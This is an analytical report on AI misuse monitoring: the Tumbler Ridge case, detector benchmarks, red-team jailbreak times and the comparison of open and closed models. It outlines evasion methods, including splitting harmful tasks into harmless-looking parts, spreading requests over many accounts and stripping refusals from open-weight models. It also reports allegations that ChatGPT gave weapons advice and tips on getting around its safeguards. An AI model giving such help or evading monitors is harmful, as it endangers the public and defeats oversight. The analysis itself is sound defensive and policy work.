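On 10 February 2026, more than seven months after OpenAI banned her from ChatGPT, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's automated systems flagged her conversations several times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to the Canadian government by two McGill University researchers (Owen and Hayes, 2026). Employees reviewed the account and debated whether to tell the police. Some urged the company's leaders to do so, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. The leaders decided that the conversations did not meet the company's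 threshold, and OpenAI closed the account without contacting the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that would have justified a referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has also argued that reporting too many people is harmful because unnecessary police visits can distress young people and their families and invade their privacy.

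The second argument is a serious one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent content and that ten of those users later attack someone. If the company reported every banned account, the police would get 999 mistaken reports for every correct one. But the dispute at OpenAI was about a case that some of its own staff had reportedly singled out. If staff singled out 100 of the 10,000 accounts, including those of five of the ten attackers, one report in 20 would be correct, which the police could probably handle. OpenAI has the records to estimate the real figures, at least for the number of accounts its reviewers wanted to refer.

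The requirement that a threat be imminent seems harder to defend. OpenAI reviewed the account more than seven months before the attack, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly and still reached a disastrous result. The requirement suits a decision about whether to send police immediately, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether anyone should look into a person's mental health or access to weapons over the following months.

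The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account that OpenAI's system for recognising returning offenders missed. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Staff had already judged her dangerous enough to ban, so missing the account was a serious failure, and it involved no difficult judgement about privacy. Without a referral, the ban alerted nobody outside the company to the danger.

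#### New rules and an apology

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts. O'Leary wrote that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She said that under the new rules the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

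According to the letter, the work with experts took place "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect but did not get an answer. If the new criteria were in force before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and might have given police Van Rootselaar's name in time.

CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, objected that OpenAI had not provided a plan for meeting its commitments and argued that Canada needed enforceable legal duties. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

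#### The lawsuits

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California, and staff and students at the school filed 30 more in September 2026 (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits and accused it of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province had said in July that it would also sue, and on 21 September it announced that it had filed in California.

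British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, that management refused, and that one phone call could have prevented the killings. No court had tested any of these allegations, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. OpenAI acknowledges the ban, the human review and the second account, but maintains that the first account did not meet the threshold it then used. Its brief public response to the province's suit expressed sympathy and neither accepted nor specifically denied the claim that management had overruled the reviewers.

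In court, OpenAI has argued mainly that the cases belong in Canada. In its motions to dismiss, it says they concern British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also argues that a California court could not compel much of the evidence about causation (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The province replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the account.

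Causation will be difficult to establish wherever the cases go ahead. A report would have given the police more than seven months to act, but they might not have found grounds to intervene. The province's claim about a single phone call may be true, but OpenAI didn't make a report, so there was no chance to find out.

In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not shown compelling reasons to keep the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Conversations about weapons and explosives will remain private for now. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

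The logs may show an earlier failure than the decision not to call the police. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made, suggested improvements and advised her on getting around its safeguards. The November report relied on unnamed sources, but the judge's ruling also mentions conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons. If ChatGPT gave that help, both its refusals and OpenAI's follow-up failed. If it gave the help on her second account, OpenAI's monitoring also missed a banned user and a new series of dangerous conversations.

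### From cases to rates

In most of these cases the provider noticed the misuse, and the failure was in how late it noticed or in what happened next. This is partly because a company can't write a case study about misuse it never found. Still, the cases show specific points where detection fails to prevent misuse. A stolen key hides the abuser's requests among legitimate ones, a finished tool still works after the account that built it is closed, and a banned person comes back under another name.

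These cases cannot show how often any of this happens. The public learned about OpenAI's June 2025 decision because the user later killed eight people. If OpenAI had called the police and they had prevented the attack, there might have been no public case. There is also no public record of the banned users who never intended to hurt anyone.

Anthropic came closer to measuring a rate when it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversaries. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. The search covered a defined period and group of users, but it could include only users whose affiliations Anthropic had recognised. For violence, OpenAI could similarly publish how many accounts it banned in a given month, how many of those reviewers wanted to refer, how many it referred,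 and how many banned users it later found on new accounts.

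## Outside tests and the comparison with open-weight models

Nobody can calculate a detection rate for a company's real traffic without knowing how much misuse that traffic contains. In a test, researchers write the harmful requests themselves, so they know how many a detector missed. But they can usually test only publicly available detectors, which may differ a lot from the ones used on ChatGPT or Claude.

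### Spotting a single harmful request

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised detection products with general-purpose models that were asked only whether a prompt was harmful. Its benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plain prompts, sorted into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The harmful prompts cover 11 kinds of misuse, from fraud to weapons.

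The general models mostly did better. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. NVIDIA's NeMo, the best of the specialised products, caught 86% of the plain prompts and 80% of the disguised ones, but it wrongly flagged 19% of harmless prompts. LLM Guard caught 80% of the disguised prompts and less than 1% of the plain ones, so it had apparently learned what a jailbreak looks like rather than what harm is. (The paper's main table seems to label these two columns the wrong way round, since its breakdown by kind of misuse shows the near-zero rates for plain prompts.)

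The "bitter lesson" is an old observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised, hand-built ones. If it holds for misuse detection, large companies benefit, because they can use strong general models as monitors. But Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to those companies' internal systems. They tested what a smaller firm might install, and their general models date from early 2025 or earlier.

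Even GPT-4's results would not justify automatic bans. Suppose its error rates per prompt applied to accounts. In the earlier example of 100 million accounts, 1,000 of them malicious, it would flag about 1.5 million innocent users, and only about one flag in 1,700 would be right.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer requests that they can classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it had separately classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A provider could therefore catch some misuse by also asking the same model whether each prompt is harmful, although this would take extra computing time.

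### Following a user across sessions

Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts hides it from detectors and also gets around refusals. When Brown and colleagues asked GPT-5 their biology questions directly, it answered about 1% correctly. A weak model that split up the questions and asked GPT-5 about the parts got about 51% right, while the weak model alone did little better than guessing.

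Brown and colleagues set their detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases and measured their precision, the share of flags that were correct. The detector that judged each request alone had a precision of about 16% when one in ten of an attacker's requests was harmful, but only 0.3% when one in a thousand was. They also tested a detector that kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history and read them together. Its precision stayed between 13% and 19%, even when only one request in 4,000 was harmful.

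This helps because requests that each have an innocent explanation can look suspicious together. Keeping the most suspicious requests, rather than the latest ones, also prevents ordinary traffic from displacing the evidence. But more than four in five flags were wrong, and malicious users are probably much rarer on a real service than in the test. A company could reasonably investigate users based on these flags, but not ban them.

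The method also needs stable identities. If someone makes 30 suspicious requests in a month from one account, the detector can analyze them all together. If the person spreads them evenly over ten accounts, it can analyze only three at a time, and those may look like a student's curiosity.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that opening new accounts takes money and effort and may look abnormal to the provider. They suggest that companies consider stronger identity or payment checks to make this harder and more expensive. Well-funded abusers can apparently afford to open many accounts at present, since the distillation campaigns used thousands of fraudulent ones.

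### Tests that stop before the ban

By December 2025, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but the expert effort needed rose from ten minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. The Decoder reported six hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. That figure is for cyber misuse, while the earlier two are for biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards got worse.

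These times show how long experts need to get forbidden answers reliably, but not how long an ordinary user could keep trying before the company closed the account. For AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company switched off some of its enforcement and let the testers read the reasoning of its internal monitors. That makes sense if the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible, since an early ban would have ended the tests. But OpenAI also counts later detection and the disruption of threats among its defences, alongside refusals and classifiers. BELLS and the benchmark by Brown and colleagues measure flagging, and AISI's figures measure resistance to attack. None of them measures how well a company investigates, whether its bans last or whether the prospect of a ban deters anyone.

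This omission could bias the results in either direction. A real attacker would lack the testers' inside knowledge and might attract an investigator's attention long before succeeding. But the attacker might also have months to work, use stolen keys or borrow a method someone else developed.

A provider could let outsiders run imitation misuse campaigns from ordinary accounts without warning its investigators. The outsiders could directly measure how long detection takes, by recording how long each account lasted, and test whether they could return after a ban. This would work at least for the kinds of misuse that testers can safely imitate.

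### Refusals that anyone can remove

Developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to limit misuse. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that the provider of a closed model controls access to it and can add filters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can disable the filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals. Davies (2025) estimated in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

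The most promising alternative may be to keep dangerous material out of the training data. AISI and its partners found that this method could resist malicious retraining over ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. But in October 2026, AISI assessed the method on open-weight protein models and found that the protection did not necessarily survive further training.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, has compared how closed and open-weight models respond to terrorist requests. The pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Four were closed and 23 were open-weight, including two from which third parties had deliberately removed the safeguards. The testers asked each question once, in text, with no jailbreak and no follow-up. Some questions stated an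 intention to cause harm, some stated a research purpose and some gave no purpose.

About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they warned about the danger but still answered. They answered 17% of requests when the testers stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the testers claimed to be researchers.

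| Kind of model | Number tested | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 4 | Claude was one of the two safest models, but resistance to terrorist misuse was uneven |
| Open-weight, safeguards intact | 21 | Falcon3 was the other safest model, with MiniMax close behind |
| Open-weight, safeguards removed | 2 | They answered 89% and 100% of requests |

The best open-weight models refused about as well as the best closed ones. Four closed models are too few for a general comparison, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. But the results suggest that keeping a model closed doesn't by itself make it better at refusing.

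The benchmark did not test whether developers can see how their models are used. If one of the closed models answered a terrorist's question, its provider might still notice the conversation later and call the police. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't do this, however well the original version refused such questions.

### The case for imperfect monitoring

People who favour closed models for safety reasons don't have to believe that monitoring is reliable. A long campaign has to avoid detection again and again, so even a weak monitor may eventually catch it. If a provider had a 10% chance of noticing an operation each week, its chance of noticing it within 26 weeks would be

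1 − 0.9^26 ≈ 94%

That is too optimistic, because the chances of detection in different weeks are not independent. If an operation has gone unnoticed for ten weeks, the monitors are probably bad at recognising it, and the provider may notice it only after it has done damage. Still, when someone runs a downloaded model, its developer has no chance of detecting the misuse.

Monitoring also gives companies information about misuse that they can share. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Sanae Takaichi because the campaign's operator kept using ChatGPT after a refusal, and OpenAI could then warn others. If the operator had used only a local model, investigators would have had to start from the published posts.

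Providers can also withdraw access to a closed model. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, shortly after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic addressed the problem and restored access worldwide on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. If the model had been open-weight, nobody could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. Control over access is therefore an advantage of closed models, but this episode doesn't show that Anthropic was good at spotting abusive customers.

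AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. The delay gives defenders time to repair software and governments time to prepare, but it is getting shorter for cyber abilities. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

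The strongest closed models were still well ahead. In a British and American evaluation that month, the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 17. A few months is little time to secure a country's hospitals, but it may be enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws a new model can find.

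### Would a blocked user lack an alternative?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the risk of releasing a model should be measured as marginal risk, the harm the model makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow. They found that research at the time was insufficient to establish that risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

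The same standard can be applied to monitoring. A company that calls its closed model safer because it watches the users should show that it reliably recognises misuse, and that the people it blocks can't get equally good help elsewhere. The companies' published record gives no detection rates, and the outside tests mostly cover other systems. If d is the share of misuse that a provider stops in time, and s is the share of those blocked users who find an adequate substitute, then the share of misuse it actually prevents is

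d × (1 − s)

With invented values of 60% for d and 80% for s, the provider prevents 12% of the misuse. Perfect detection would raise this only to 20%. On this view, requiring developers to keep their models closed would give up the benefits of open models, such as independent research and private use, for a fairly small reduction in harm.

Brown and colleagues' results partly support this argument. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, got 73% of their biology questions right both alone and with GPT-5's help, so an attacker who lost access to GPT-5 would have done no worse on them. However, the test favours Qwen3 because the researchers kept only questions on which a Qwen3 model agreed with two others about the answer. They also spent less effort optimising the divided tasks for this comparison. With Gemini 2.5's help, Qwen3's score rose by 12 percentage points. The older Qwen2.5-72B gained 10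 points with GPT-5's help and 20 with Gemini's.

A user refused by one closed model might be able to use another closed model instead of an open-weight one. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the estimated cost of defeating the safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading closed models. Switching to another closed model would, however, give a second company a chance to notice the misuse.

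The marginal-risk argument is weaker for new abilities. A developer can't use it to justify releasing the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because no open substitute exists yet. Releasing another model adds little risk of phishing or routine propaganda, since open models are already good enough for both. But keeping the most advanced hacking abilities out of open models for even a few months could prevent serious harm.

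### What abusers choose

OpenAI has observed that Chinese covert influence work favours locally run open-weight models, though some operators still used ChatGPT for tasks such as editing reports. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found a similar mix among hackers, who were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency had seen a marked rise in attacks since September, but described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new.

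These observations show that displacement happens, but not how often or why. An influence operator may run a local model to avoid OpenAI's investigators, or because it is cheap and keeps sensitive work on the operator's own computers. Monitoring has deterred the operator from using ChatGPT only in the first case.

The abuse that remains on closed models is just as hard to interpret. Abusers may stay because these models offer something the alternatives don't, in which case blocking an abuser does some good. Brown and colleagues point out that a provider's faster hardware and additional tools could help even an attacker who already has a copy of the same model, so the advantage need not be greater intelligence. Abusers may instead stay because they don't expect to be caught, or because they can easily replace a banned account.

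A rational abuser will use a closed model whenever its advantage over the alternatives outweighs the risk from detection. Their use of Claude or ChatGPT shows only that the advantage is greater than the risk, which could be because the advantage is large or because the risk is close to zero.

Attackers go to some trouble to buy resold access to closed models when they could download open-weight models for free. They may do this because closed models are much more useful to them, or because stolen access is cheaper than the hardware needed to run a strong open-weight model. To find out which, researchers would need to follow the same abusers after a ban and compare how much they achieved before and after it.

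The few cases in which anyone has seen what users did next give mixed evidence. The biology platform sent refused requests to a competitor's closed model, while Mali's surveillance system kept running on local models. Zhipu's researchers also switched to other closed models, but people trying to copy a leading American model have an unusual reason to stay with closed ones.
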